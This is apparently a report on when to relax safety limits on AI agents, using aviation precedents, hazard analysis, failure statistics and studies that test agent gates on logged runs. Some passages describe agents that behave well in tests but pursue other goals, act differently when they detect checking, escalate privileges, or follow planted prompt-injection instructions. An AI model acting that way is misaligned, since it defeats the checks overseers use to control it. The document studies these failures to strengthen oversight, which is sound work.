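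After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, to activate only once per event, and to stop while the pilots still had enough control to raise the nose. Boeing and the FAA also analysed the safety of the whole function together. When the FAA (2020) cleared the MAX to fly again, it explained that they had found another computer failure, which was extremely rare but would have needed a quick response from the pilots. Boeing added a monitor to catch it. The FAA spent more than 60,000 hours on the full review of the aircraft, far more than any company could spend on a routine change to an AI agent's permissions.

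### Accidents as failures of control

The MCAS software did not break down on either flight. It did what its designers had specified for the reading it received. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) suits such accidents because it treats them as failures of control and does not require any part to break. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, describe four steps:

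1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to those losses.
2. They draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands to each part and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, they ask whether it could cause harm if it is missing, unnecessary, badly timed, or in force for too long or too short a time.
4. They look for reasons why this might happen, such as late feedback or a controller's mistaken belief about the system.

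Barrett and colleagues provide a table of prompts for the fourth step, written for people who must keep control of an AI system. One prompt describes authorities who relax a constraint after a period without accidents, when the good record may have been luck. Another describes an AI that behaves well in tests and pursues other goals afterwards. They also recommend management-of-change procedures to stop people from weakening controls when they alter a system. They tested the table on an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agents scan chats for bomb threats, and found many of the prompts relevant. Because they chose the example themselves and did not compare the table with other methods, the trial shows that people can use the table, but not that they would find more hazards with it than with other methods. They acknowledge that no method can guarantee a complete list.

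The closest published match to the database case is *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), a study of a coding agent inside an AI company. It describes a typical company based on public documents, then lists six losses and eight hazards. The hazards include an agent with more permissions than its task requires and safeguards that no longer match what the model can do. The study treats "change permissions" as a command an engineer gives, and lists three ways it can go wrong: the engineer leaves excessive permissions in place, changes permissions that were already right, or acts only after the agent has finished the task.

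The researchers also read AI companies' published safety frameworks as if they were early design documents. They found a named authority that could expand a model's deployment before a full audit, but none with the matching power to reduce it. They also couldn't find out who was responsible for keeping access policies up to date. The companies may have such people but not say so publicly.

Carlucci and colleagues used a third method, which looks at how ordinary variations in work combine, to identify a way for safeguards to weaken together. The same policies shape the engineer's work, the agent's permissions, the code review and the monitoring. Over several months, staff may grant a few exceptions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the review process unchanged while the agent produces more and more code. The same pressure to get work done leads to all of these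 decisions, and each one reduces safety even though it looks reasonable.

The study relies on public documents, so the researchers could not check whether any of this happens in practice. Fillingham is an author of both papers, so they are not independent evidence for the method.

### Reviewing the database request

Suppose the company in the database example has this entry on file for its ban:

> The agent may not write to production. In its first month it wrote a script that deleted a column the billing system still used. We have no test copy. An engineer reads every script before running it, and we make a backup each night.

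Lifting the ban, as the team has asked the company to do, would remove two safeguards, and the request deals with only one of them. A test copy now exists, and if the billing system also runs against it, a script like the first one should fail there. But the entry also mentions an engineer who reads every script, and nobody would do that under the new arrangement.

A short HAZOP can show what else the engineer was doing. The intention is for the script that passed the test to run once on production, at a suitable time, and finish.

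| Guide word | What could happen | What the engineer does now | What could replace the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of | The script stops halfway | Sees the error and undoes the changes | Automatic undo and an alert to the engineer on duty |
| More | The script locks a busy table for ten minutes | Runs it at night | Fixed hours and a time limit on locks |
| Other than | Someone edits the script after it passes | Might notice the difference | A check that the file is identical to the tested one |
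| As well as | The script also copies customer data into a less protected table | Might notice while reading | A list of tables the script may write to |
| Early | The script runs before the software that needs it is ready | Asks the software team | A check of the software version |

The table covers the agent's actions but not the company's. An STPA review would also cover how the company withdraws the permission if something goes wrong. If only the database administrator can change the agent's login, and she is asleep when the agent starts damaging database tables, the engineer on duty cannot stop it. The review should therefore require that whoever is on duty can withdraw the permission and knows whether a script that is already running will then stop or finish.

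None of these findings is a reason to refuse the request outright, but the team would have to build the missing controls first. If the company then approves the change, somebody should rewrite the entry on file. Otherwise, in a year, another team may ask to remove the time limit on locks without knowing that it replaced an engineer's judgement.

### Working without failure rates

Engineers can estimate how often a relief valve fails because plants have kept records on similar valves for decades. There are no comparable records for AI agents, and this is the most serious objection to borrowing these methods. Carlucci and colleagues considered numerical risk modelling for loss of control and rejected it. They found no established way to break such an accident into steps, no past catastrophe from which to estimate a frequency, and no sufficiently mature tests of a model's tendency to misbehave.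 A company might measure how often its agent writes a harmful migration, but it would have to repeat the measurement for each new version of the model.

AI safeguards may also fail together. Suppose a company uses one language model to write migrations, write the tests for them and monitor the results. If the tests and the monitoring each miss 1 harmful script in 10, and their failures are independent, both will miss 1 in 100. But a model that lacks information about a certain kind of lock may fail to account for it in the script, the tests and the monitoring. If the two checks always miss the same scripts, together they miss 1 in 10, the same as either check alone.

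This is a good argument against loosening a constraint because someone multiplied four guesses and got a small number. But a reviewer can find missing controls without any failure rates. Nobody needed a failure rate to see that MCAS read a single sensor on an aircraft that had two, and the controls in the database table don't depend on any numbers. A reviewer can also list the safeguards and ask what each depends on, which is enough to notice that the same model wrote the script and its test.

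Carlucci and colleagues also decided against HAZOP, because it assumes that each part of a process has a clear intention and that nobody is working against it. The first assumption is a problem for an agent with broad duties, but less so for a single permission, such as running a tested migration, whose intention can be stated in one sentence. The second assumption is harder to defend, and guide words will not reveal much about an agent that deliberately hides what it is doing.

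A qualitative review also has trouble separating serious hazards from trivial ones. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank theirs because they had no operating data and did not want to imply precision they lacked. The database reviewer could reasonably rank a stopped script above a badly timed one, but could not estimate how often either would happen or whether the new controls would make them rare enough. The company would need evidence of how the agent behaves to judge that.

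## How much operating experience justifies a looser limit

Aviation regulators have been loosening one safety limit based on operating records since the 1970s. In 1953, American regulators barred aircraft with two or three engines from any route that took them more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport, measured at their speed with one engine stopped. Piston engines then failed about once every 4,000 flight hours, according to *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim*, DeSantis's (2013) history of the rule. The limit reduced the time an aircraft had to stay in the air after an engine failure, though it did nothing to prevent failures.

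Jet engines proved far more reliable. Regulators exempted three-engine aircraft in 1964 and then relaxed the limit for twins in steps.

| Year | Limit for twins | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 75 minutes | Caribbean routes, with mild weather and many airports |
| 1985 | 120 minutes | The airline has flown that aircraft and engine for 12 months |
| 1988 | 180 minutes | The airline has flown 12 months under the 120-minute limit |
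| 2000 | 207 minutes | North Pacific only, when weather or airport conditions rule out 180 |
| 2007 | Over 180 minutes | Mostly limited to named remote regions |

Flights beyond the 60-minute limit are called extended operations, or ETOPS. When Boeing first asked for approval to fly them in 1980, Lynn Helms, the head of the FAA, told the company it would be "a cold day in hell" before he agreed. Helms worried less about how often engines failed than about whether the remaining engine could keep the aircraft flying, power its electrical and hydraulic systems, and clear ice at the lower altitudes where ice forms. Boeing offered more sources of electrical power and longer-lasting fire suppression in the cargo hold, and Helms had reportedly changed his mind by the time he left in 1984.

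### What the FAA requires besides a good record

The current conditions for aircraft are in Appendix K of the American airworthiness rules, the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*. On the ordinary route to approval, all the aircraft in the world with a given combination of airframe and engine must together have run their engines for at least 250,000 hours. The FAA may accept fewer if the maker can point to compensating factors, such as experience with a similar aircraft. The rate at which engines shut down in flight, averaged over 12 months, must also be low enough for the limit requested:

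- up to 120 minutes: 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, or one in 20,000 hours
- up to 180 minutes: 0.02, or one in 50,000 hours
- beyond 180 minutes: 0.01, or one in 100,000 hours

An aircraft with a rate between 0.02 and 0.05 can get the 120-minute limit only if the maker lists repairs or changes that would lower the rate to 0.02. The maker must also report the circumstances and cause of every shutdown. At a rate of 0.02, a record of 250,000 hours contains five shutdowns, few enough for engineers to study each one.

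The airline needs separate approval. Its mechanics must track oil consumption and engine condition, do an extra check before each extended flight, and follow special procedures when working on both engines, because a mechanic could repeat the same mistake on both. Dispatchers must choose diversion airports with acceptable weather and load enough fuel to reach them even if the cabin loses pressure and the aircraft has to fly low. Cargo fire suppression must last for the longest permitted diversion plus 15 minutes. According to the FAA's guidance for airlines, *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), approval "was never limited to engine reliability alone". Engines cause only about one diversion in four, according to an industry report that Defense Daily summarized in about 2003. The others are due to sick passengers, fires and other faults. For this reason, the 2007 rule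 also covers passenger aircraft with three or four engines when they fly more than 180 minutes from an airport.

The conditions also improved the engines. Before 1985, the FAA thought 0.02 was the lowest shutdown rate the industry could achieve, but the rate had fallen to 0.01 or lower by the time the FAA (2007) issued the new rule. The agency credits design changes and aggressive maintenance. If it had lifted the limit without conditions once engines seemed good enough, manufacturers would have had less reason to improve them.

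In 1987, reviewers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, commissioned by the FAA, noted that the limit in the early rules assumed still air. A strong headwind could lengthen a 120-minute diversion by 20 percent or more, and the fire suppression might run out before the aircraft landed. The FAA also did not require airlines to practise a long diversion on one engine, so passengers might be on board the first time a crew flew one. Some airlines had practised voluntarily and found problems. Appendix K now requires the aircraft's maker to make such a flight before approval. An aircraft's record of normal flying contains very little of the situation that a looser limit makes more dangerous, so somebody has to test that situation separately.

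### The Boeing 777's approval at delivery

A new aircraft has no operating record. Under the 1988 conditions, airlines would have had to keep the Boeing 777 close to airports until its engines had run for 250,000 hours, and few would have bought a long-range aircraft on those terms. Boeing therefore asked for the 180-minute limit from the first day of service and offered tests in place of experience.

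The FAA agreed in principle and set special conditions in 1994. Boeing had to design the engines and their systems to prevent shutdowns, and show that it had dealt with the faults that caused shutdowns or diversions on earlier aircraft. It also had to run an engine through 3,000 simulated flights and an aircraft through 1,000, and fix any relevant problem before approval. During testing, the 777 made eight diversions of three hours each on one engine.

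A member of the pilots' union committee following the plan called it "a pure marketing ploy". Richard Livingston, who chaired an association of airline passengers, objected that "no amount of testing can take the place of real life". Airbus also opposed the plan, but it had a commercial motive because its competing four-engine A340 needed no approval. European regulators compromised by allowing 120 minutes at first. They would allow 180 after 20,000 hours for two of the engine types and after 50,000 hours for the third, which was not derived from an existing engine. The FAA granted 180 minutes in May 1995, but United Airlines kept to 120 for the first few months to satisfy its pilots.

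The FAA supported its decision with the record of the Airbus A320. Four months after the A320 entered service, one version had an engine shutdown rate of 0.14, seven times the limit for 180 minutes, and it took 16 months to show an acceptable rate. There had been only two shutdowns in two years, and the early rate was high mainly because the aircraft had flown so few hours. The FAA concluded that the A320 had been reliable from the start, although the 16 months had looked like a strong argument for waiting.

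The 777's later record supports the FAA's decision. In March 2003, a United 777 shut down an engine over the Pacific and flew for 177 minutes on the other before landing safely in Hawaii. DeSantis argues that testing worked because manufacturers had already brought many new engines into service and knew which faults to look for. He contrasts this with the Boeing 787, which entered service in 2011, also with 180-minute approval. It was the first Boeing jet with lithium-ion batteries, and Boeing knew much less about how these batteries failed than about how engines did. In January 2013, the batteries on two 787s failed within nine days, one of them on an aircraft that had flown only 169 hours, and regulators grounded all 50 in service.

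AI agents are closer to the batteries, since there is no long record of their failures from which to design such tests.

### How likely is a second failure?

An eight-hour flight puts 16 hours on a twin's engines. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, the expected number per flight is

16 × 0.00002 = 0.00032,

or one shutdown about every 3,100 flights. If the engines fail independently, the chance that the other one stops during a three-hour diversion is 3 × 0.00002 = 0.00006. The chance of both on the same flight is then

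0.00032 × 0.00006 ≈ 0.00000002,

or about one in 52 million flights. This is only approximate, because the aircraft is three hours from an airport for only part of the flight, and because the remaining engine has to work harder.

Now suppose that one shutdown in every 1,000 has a cause that also stops the other engine. The chance of losing both becomes

0.00032 × (0.001 + 0.00006) ≈ 0.00000034,

or about one in 3 million flights, 18 times higher. Defense Daily makes the same assumption but prints a result about 100 times too high. Its concern was reasonable, though. In 1983, an Air Canada 767 ran out of fuel because of a mistake in converting units, and in 2001 an Air Transat A330 lost its fuel through a leak over the Atlantic. Both crews glided to a runway. In each case the engines themselves were sound, and a third or fourth engine would have stopped too.

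EASA's *AMC 20-6 rev. 2*, the EU aviation regulator's guidance, states that accidents involving engines come mainly from shared causes, human error, and engines that break apart. Yet it bases its shutdown limits on the risk of independent failures. A low shutdown rate is therefore good evidence against losing both engines to independent failures, which is the less likely way to lose them. Shared causes need their own safeguards, such as the low-fuel warning that the FAA added in 2007.

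### Choosing the acceptable risk first

Modern jets were having about 0.3 fatal accidents per million flying hours, and EASA wanted extended operations to be at least as safe. It allotted a hundredth of that rate, 3 per billion hours, to the loss of both engines from independent causes, then calculated the engine shutdown rates that would meet this target. The rough calculation above gives 2.4 per billion hours, slightly below the target.

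Regulators did the same when they allowed aircraft to fly closer together. Controllers used to keep aircraft above 29,000 feet 2,000 feet apart vertically. In 1997 they began reducing this to 1,000 feet, starting over the North Atlantic. ICAO had already limited the risk from errors in the equipment that holds an aircraft at its altitude to 2.5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours. Collisions are far too rare for anyone to check that figure by counting them, so specialists measured how far aircraft strayed from their assigned altitudes, which all aircraft do slightly, and calculated the collision risk from that.

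Engine shutdowns serve the same purpose. A record of 250,000 engine-hours covers about 15,600 eight-hour twin-engine flights, enough for several shutdowns but almost certainly no independent double failure. The FAA counts single shutdowns, which are usually harmless, and calculates the probability of a double failure.

A company could also set its acceptable risk before looking at the agent's record. Otherwise the team that wants the permission can decide that whatever record exists is long enough.

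### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has completed n runs without doing any damage. If each run has the same probability p of causing damage, independently of the others, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that the record leaves plausible, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three says that if n independent trials produce no harm, the 95 percent upper bound on the probability of harm per trial is about 3/n.

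In the database example, suppose engineers have run 300 of the agent's migrations on production after each passed on the test copy, and none did damage. The upper bound on the chance of damage is 3/300, or 1 in 100. If a bad migration costs $50,000, the upper bound on expected harm is $500 a run. To show that expected harm is within a $100 cap, the company needs an upper bound of 1 in 500, which takes 1,500 clean runs, or 75 weeks at 20 migrations a week. If one of the runs does damage, the company needs about 2,400 runs in total.

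The rule bounds the risk using only the operating record, so the true risk may be much lower, and the team could fairly object that 75 weeks is too long to wait. As with the 777, a company can add evidence from tests and from fixing known faults.

The record may also be weaker evidence than the rule suggests. If the 300 migrations came in 30 batches of nearly identical scripts, the scripts in each batch would tend to succeed or fail together. The company would then have closer to 30 independent trials, and an upper bound of 1 in 10. And if nearly all the migrations added a column to a table, they would be little evidence about a migration that deletes one.

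With few operating hours, an airline can also exceed a failure limit by chance. The FAA gives the example of an airline with ten twin-engine aircraft, each flying ten hours a day. Their engines run for 73,000 hours a year, so a single shutdown gives a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine hours and puts the airline over the 0.01 limit for the next 12 months. Airlines feared losing their approval through bad luck. The FAA replied that it would not revoke approval because of a high rate alone. It expects the airline to investigate each shutdown, and may shorten the permitted diversion time or withdraw approval if it finds a common cause or a fault in the airline's programme. A company whose agent runs 20 migrations a week would likewise have to investigate each failure and act on the causes, because it would have too few failures to calculate a reliable rate.

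### What an agent's record can prove

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, recommends relaxing approval requirements as AI agents demonstrate reliability, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". It advises developers to base the decision on performance data but does not specify how many runs an agent should complete or what failure rate is low enough.

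While the 60-minute rule was in force, twin-engine aircraft built up millions of engine-hours on short routes. Those hours were useful evidence because an engine cruising over land works much as it does over the ocean. An agent's record under a ban is less useful. If the agent has never had write access to production, its clean record there shows only that the access restriction worked.

The 300 migrations that engineers ran by hand are better evidence, but they mostly show the quality of the scripts. They don't show what the agent would do if a script stopped halfway and the agent could rerun it or write a second script to repair the damage. The engineers may also have corrected some scripts before running them. If they removed a damaging fault from 6 of the 300, the agent's own rate of damaging faults is 2 percent, even though production was never harmed. The company should count every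 script that an engineer corrected or refused, much as the FAA counts shutdowns. Even that count will be misleading if the agent behaves differently when it detects that someone is checking its work.

Operating experience with one version of a model may not carry over to the next. An engine's design stays largely the same while its record builds up, and regulators have a method for dealing with changes. EASA normally expects 100,000 engine-hours for a new engine but 50,000 for one derived from an approved engine, and adjusts the figure after comparing the turbines, controls, piping and connections to the aircraft. Nobody has a comparable list of parts for language models. Developers also often replace a model within a year, so the company might never reach 1,500 runs on one version. Agents that change through their own experience, which Bengio and colleagues call "a moving target", are even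 harder to assess because they have no fixed version to test.

When an agent's model is updated, the operating record of the test system and the undo mechanism still applies if they are unchanged. The agent's own record should start again with each version, unless experiments show that logs from the old model predict how the new one behaves.

### Supervised trials and small first steps

The best answer to these objections is to gather operating experience under the new permission while someone monitors it. On the first airline flight under the new rules, in February 1985, eleven FAA representatives on board monitored the engine readings. The route stayed within 75 minutes of an airport.

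In the database example, the agent could run migrations on production while an engineer watches each one and can stop it. The company records a failure every time the engineer steps in to prevent damage. The trial should be short, since people who approve one routine action after another stop paying attention.

The company could also limit how much damage the agent can do while its operating record is short. If the company caps expected harm at $100 per run, the largest loss it can allow in a run is $100 divided by the upper bound on the probability of failure per run.

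| Clean runs | Upper bound on probability of damage | Largest loss allowed per run |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | $1,000 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | $10,000 |
| 1,500 | 1 in 500 | $50,000 |

The agent would start on tables where the worst accident costs less than $1,000 and move on to more valuable ones as its track record grows.

A weakness of this plan is that the low-stakes tables are probably the little-used ones. A migration that locks a table for ten minutes does no harm if nobody is using it, so even 1,500 clean runs on little-used tables would not show whether the agent can safely change a busy one.

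It would be better to reduce the loss from each accident, even if accidents remain just as likely. If automatic undo, a time limit on locks and a fresh backup cut the worst loss on a busy table from $50,000 to $10,000, the agent could start work there after 300 clean runs instead of 1,500. The company would first have to test the undo on a busy table, just as Boeing had to fly the 777 for three hours on one engine. Some losses can't be reduced this way. Once a script has copied customer data outside the company, undo can't retrieve it, so the company should keep blocking that action however good the agent's record is.

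## Testing a proposed rule change on an AI agent

A company can test a proposed rule on records it already has, without waiting for an operating record under the new rule. Companies often log what their agents do, including each tool call, the monitor's score for it and the outcome. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, worked out how much of a rule change's risk such logs can establish and compared their answers with live runs.

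The researchers' main agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computer where mistakes do no lasting damage, and does programming tasks by typing commands. A second model scores each command for risk before it runs, and a gate then allows or blocks it. The existing gate allows every command. The proposed gates would block any command that scores above a threshold. After blocking a command, a stopping gate would end the whole attempt at the task, called an episode, while a retry gate would let the agent try something else. The researchers count an episode as harmful if the agent uses the network, changes files or runs destructive commands outside two working folders, or gives itself higher privileges.

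### Replaying a logged episode

Zhao and colleagues explain the method with an invented episode of four steps, numbered 0 to 3, which score 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. The proposed gate blocks anything above 0.94. To replay the episode, an analyst applies the old and new rules to the recorded scores, one step at a time, until they give different results, which happens here at step 2. Steps 0 and 1 would have happened under the new gate too. From step 2 on, the log records a run that the new gate would have interrupted.

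A stopping gate would have ended this episode at step 2, preventing any harm at step 3 but not at step 1. The log contains no such stop, so the company has to state how it will count one. Zhao and colleagues count it as a failed task and still count any harm the agent had already done. A retry gate would have shown the agent a refusal, and the log doesn't record how the agent would have responded.

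The analyst sorts every logged episode in this way:

- **Agreeing:** the two rules never disagree, so the logged outcome still holds.
- **Stopped:** the new rule ends the episode, so the analyst uses the declared value of a stop.
- **Continuing:** the new rule changes what happens and the agent carries on, so the analyst needs other evidence.

The probability of harm under the new rule is then a sum:

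P(harm) = P(harm, agreeing) + P(harm, stopped) + P(harm, continuing).

The log and the declared stop value give the first two terms. Without more evidence, the analyst can only set limits on the third, by assuming first that the agent does no further harm in any continuing episode, and then that it does harm in all of them.

This works only under some assumptions, which the log itself cannot confirm:

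- Nothing else changes. The model, tools, users and other software stay as they were.
- The agent does not know about the new rule before the rule first acts.
- Each rule gives the same answer whenever someone applies it to the same recorded inputs.
- The declared value of a stop is correct.

The last assumption can matter a lot. From a log of 1,000 episodes, the researchers predicted that 3.9 percent would be harmful under a stopping gate, and live runs gave 3.0 percent. But the gate stopped another 37.2 percent before any harm had occurred. If a stopped episode later causes harm with probability p, perhaps because the agent left something half-finished, the total harm rate becomes 0.039 + 0.372p, which exceeds 10 percent once p is above about 0.16.

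### Two gates that let the agent retry

In their largest experiment, Zhao and colleagues logged 7,200 episodes with every command allowed, and 34.5 percent of them were harmful. They then considered two retry gates with different thresholds. They had decided in advance to approve a gate if it kept harm at or below 25 percent and task success at or above 37 percent, with 95 percent confidence in each figure.

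| | Lenient gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a blocked command | 14% | 41% |
| Harm, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm, from the log and reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision from the log alone | None | None |
| Decision with reruns | Refuse | Approve |
| Decision from live runs | Refuse | Approve |

The strict gate shows where these ranges come from. The two rules agreed throughout 4,271 episodes, of which 387 were harmful. In another 92, the gate first blocked a command at the very last step, when the agent had no further chance to act, and 23 of those were already harmful. That left 2,837 episodes open. If all of them had ended in harm, the total would have been

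(387 + 23 + 2,837) / 7,200 = 45.1 percent.

If the agent had given up after every refusal, only the harm it had done earlier would count, and the total would be 10.0 percent. A longer log of the same kind would not narrow the range, because it would still contain no refusals.

To prepare for this, the researchers had saved a copy of the sandbox before every high-scoring command. They restored the copy from just before the first blocked command, refused the command and let the agent continue. Of the 2,837 open episodes, 730 ended up harmful, including those where the harm happened before the refusal. Replacing 2,837 with 730 in the sum gives 15.8 percent. The researchers recorded their predictions before looking at the live results.

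The predictions were close, but live harm exceeded them by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points in all four experiments of this type. The researchers compared only the files, so the restored sandboxes may have differed slightly from the originals in other ways. If reruns misjudge the chance of harm by up to γ, and a share m of all episodes depends on them, the overall estimate can be wrong by up to mγ. Zhao and colleagues prove that once mγ is as large as the gap between the true harm and the ceiling, no number of reruns can reliably show that the gate is safe. For the strict gate, the gap is about 9.2 percentage points and m is 0.41, so the reruns would have to be wrong by about 22 points to reach that limit. A much smaller error would be enough for a gate with harm just below the ceiling.

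The reruns took 31,706 calls to the agent, 15 percent of the number used to run both gates live on every task. A smaller live test would also have been enough, so that comparison overstates the savings. The researchers estimated that a live test just large enough to reach both correct decisions nine times in ten would have needed twice as many calls as the reruns. But producing the log took another 102,779 calls. For a company that had to create a log for the purpose, the live test would have taken about half as many calls as logging and replay combined. Replay saves calls when the log already exists, and it also avoids exposing real users to an untested rule.

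Skipping the reruns and assuming that the agent stops at every refusal would have led to the wrong decision on both gates. This assumption leaves out any harm the agent does and any tasks it finishes after a refusal. It therefore puts harm under the lenient gate at 24.4 percent, just below the ceiling, and success under the strict gate at 33.4 percent, below the 37 percent minimum.

### What can make a log useless

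Many logs record whether an episode was harmful but not when the harm happened. On 300 episodes with a stopping gate, Zhao and colleagues could show with 95 percent confidence that the harm rate was at most 6.4 percent if the log recorded harm at each step, but only that it was at most 15.9 percent if the log did not. A company that wants to use its logs this way has to decide what to record before it has a particular change in mind.

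Old logs are almost useless for replay once the model changes. In the study, a new model given the recorded inputs from 99 episodes reproduced none of them. The original model reproduced all 99 on the same software, but only 2 after a change to the low-level code that did its arithmetic. This supports the previous section's recommendation to restart an agent's record with each version.

Old episodes can still be used to test for particular failures. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) runs new code at chosen points in a recorded episode and supplies the recorded answers everywhere else. For each of six recorded failures, its tests detected the fault and accepted the corrected version. The database company could use such a test to check whether a proposed rule would have stopped the script that deleted the billing column.

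Telling the agent about a gate also changes its behaviour. In 400 matched sets of runs, a stopping gate ended 153 episodes when the agent did not know about it and 181 when the prompt mentioned it. Harm occurred in 10 of 400 episodes in each case. The experiment cannot separate the effect of knowing about the gate from the effect of any change in wording, but a prediction based on the old logs would still have been wrong about how often the gate acts.

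Longer tasks leave more uncertainty, because each extra step is another chance for the rules to disagree. With a retry gate and a limit of 40 steps, the two rules agreed at every step in only 57 percent of episodes, and the log alone was enough only to place the harm rate between 4.3 and 47.3 percent.

A test's starting point also affects its result. Zhao and colleagues had one agent begin a task and a second agent finish it in the same workspace. The second agent did harm in 11.5 percent of these relays, in just under 12 percent of tests that started from a saved copy of the first agent's workspace, and in 17.8 percent of tests that started from a clean workspace. The clean start overstated the harm here, but on another system it could just as easily understate it. Both agents did harm in 8.5 percent of relays, over four times the roughly 2 percent expected from multiplying their separate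 rates.

### Why a strict rule's log cannot settle a looser one

Replay works best when the proposed rule is stricter than the existing one. If the database company already let its agent write to production and wanted to ban those writes, the logs would contain every write the agent had made and any damage that followed. An analyst could use them to count the accidents that a ban would have prevented.

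The company wants to lift the ban. Its logs from under the ban end when the agent hands a script to an engineer, so every episode in which the agent would use its new permission would continue past the end of the log.

Zhao and colleagues give an example of how little one can learn from such a log. A gate blocks every action, and someone proposes to allow them all. An action does damage only if the system is in an outdated state, and nobody has recorded whether it was. Because no action ever ran, the log would look the same whether the state had been outdated 10 percent of the time or 90 percent. After the change, the probability of damage would be 10 percent in the first case and 90 percent in the second. In the database example, the missing fact could be the age of the test copy. If the company had recorded it, reviewers could at least see from the log how often a script passed its test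 on old data.

Lenders have the same problem, since they learn whether people repay only if they grant the loan. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives bail as another example, because judges can observe reoffending only among defendants they release. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly warns that when companies replay old work to compare ways of assigning it, an agent's record may look good because the existing policy sent the hard tasks elsewhere. If engineers have always written the riskiest migrations themselves, the agent's 300 clean scripts may reflect easier work.

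Zhao and colleagues advise companies to collect logs under the most permissive gate that is safe. For a production database, a permissive gate may never be safe, so the company would have to try the looser rule somewhere else. The researchers did not test loosening a rule. All their logs came from a gate that let every action run, so even the retry gates were stricter than the original. Their rerun method should still apply in principle. The company would save the sandbox's state before each refusal, restore it later and allow the action. But an allowed action can affect systems outside the sandbox, such as a mail server or a payment service, which the saved state does not include.

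A simpler test covers one action at a time. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, planted malicious instructions in material that an agent would read, then froze the agent's request for an action. The same request went to the service under broad and narrow permissions, starting from the same state each time. Across five small models and 128 scenarios, the agents requested 2,054 actions outside their task after reading the planted text. The broad permissions let 1,649 of them run, and the narrow ones let none. The other 405 failed for unrelated reasons even with broad permissions, so a company that counted every refusal under the narrow permissions would overestimate the number of actions they prevented by about a quarter.

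This method shows exactly which requests a looser permission would let through. It cannot show what the agent would do next, because the agent receives a different message when a request succeeds than when the service refuses it. Hagverdiyev therefore measured the next step separately and did not treat it as a matched comparison.

A company could gather similar evidence continuously. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs a coding agent's command, reports its effects to a language model, and keeps the result only if the model approves. While the ban is still in force, the database company could run each tested migration on a disposable copy of production and record what changed. A command may set something to run at the next start-up, so the approving model also has to look for delayed actions and must not treat the absence of observed effects as proof of safety.

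### A rule for admitting changes

Once a company has test results, it has to decide whether they are good enough. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, tested one rule for making this decision in a simulated lender. The lender's screening system may revise its own harness but never its model's weights. Akhtyamov's reason is that a reviewer can read, test and reverse an edit to instructions or code, whereas a change to the weights cannot be split into separate edits for review.

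The system screens people whose names match entries such as official designations, bad press or political office, and flags a case if the person owns at least 25 percent of the company concerned. Partway through the simulation, the regulator reinterprets the rule, for example by raising the threshold to 40 percent, dropping a type of match, or changing how to count ownership through a chain of companies. After each reinterpretation, the old harness flags too many people, so the correct repair is to loosen the screen. The simulation tests whether the gate can allow that repair without also letting the system loosen the screen too far.

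Analysts review every flagged case but only 5 percent of the cleared ones. They therefore see all the false alarms and very few of the people the system should have flagged and didn't. The system proposes changes that would reduce the errors it can see, and the gate admits a change only if

ĝ − 1.96 √v > 0 and r ≤ 0.005.

The gate calculates these terms by running the old and new harness on the same past cases:

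- ĝ = (b − c) / n is the reduction in the type of error that prompted the change. Here n is the number of cases where that error was possible, b is the number that the old harness got wrong and the new one gets right, and c is the number that went the other way.
- v = (b + c) / n² − (b − c)² / n³ is an estimate of the variance of ĝ. Subtracting 1.96 √v gives the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval, so the improvement has to be larger than chance would easily explain.
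- r is the share of all the cases the old harness got right that the new one gets wrong.

In one run, the system proposed to stop treating official designations as a reason to flag anyone. Among 4,561 people it should have cleared, this removed 287 false alarms and added 4, so ĝ was 283 / 4,561, or 6.2 percent, with a lower limit of 5.5 percent. But of the 6,696 cases the old harness had got right, the new one got 864 wrong, mostly by clearing people it should have flagged. This made r 12.9 percent, far above the 0.5 percent allowed, so the gate rejected the change despite the drop in false alarms.

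Over 90 runs, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposed changes, and none of them increased errors on past cases the gate had not used. Akhtyamov then replaced the gate with a simpler check that admitted any change that reduced the visible errors in recent cases. It admitted 550 changes, 309 of them harmful. In 49 of the 90 runs, the system ended up missing more than 10 percent of the people it should have flagged. In one group of runs it missed 79.7 percent on average, while its false-alarm rate was as low as that of a perfect repair. The database team is in much the same position as this simpler check, because it sees the ban's drawbacks more easily than its benefits.

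The gate also rejected correct changes. When Akhtyamov left the past cases labelled according to the old interpretation, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 that were exactly the correct repair, because every correct change looked like an error under the old labels. Someone therefore has to write down the new interpretation and relabel the past cases before the gate can work, and the gate will enforce any mistake that person makes.

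Even with the right labels, the gate sometimes blocked the correct repair. The simulation reverses 2 percent of outcomes at random, so a large repair can turn some previously correct cases wrong by chance. In the 10 runs where the ownership rule changed most, this often pushed r above the 0.5 percent limit. The gate rejected the exact repair 24 times, and the system recovered in only 5 of those runs. With a limit of 1 percent, the system recovered in all 10, and the gate still admitted nothing harmful.

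The experiment used no language model. A fixed program acted as the agent, and another program picked changes at random from a list that included the correct one. The cases used to check for harmful changes came from the same simulated stream as the cases the gate used, which made it unlikely that many would slip through. The comparison with the simpler check is more informative than the figure of zero harmful changes. It shows how badly an approval rule can go wrong if it relies on visible errors, though the size of the effect depends on how few cleared cases the analysts review.

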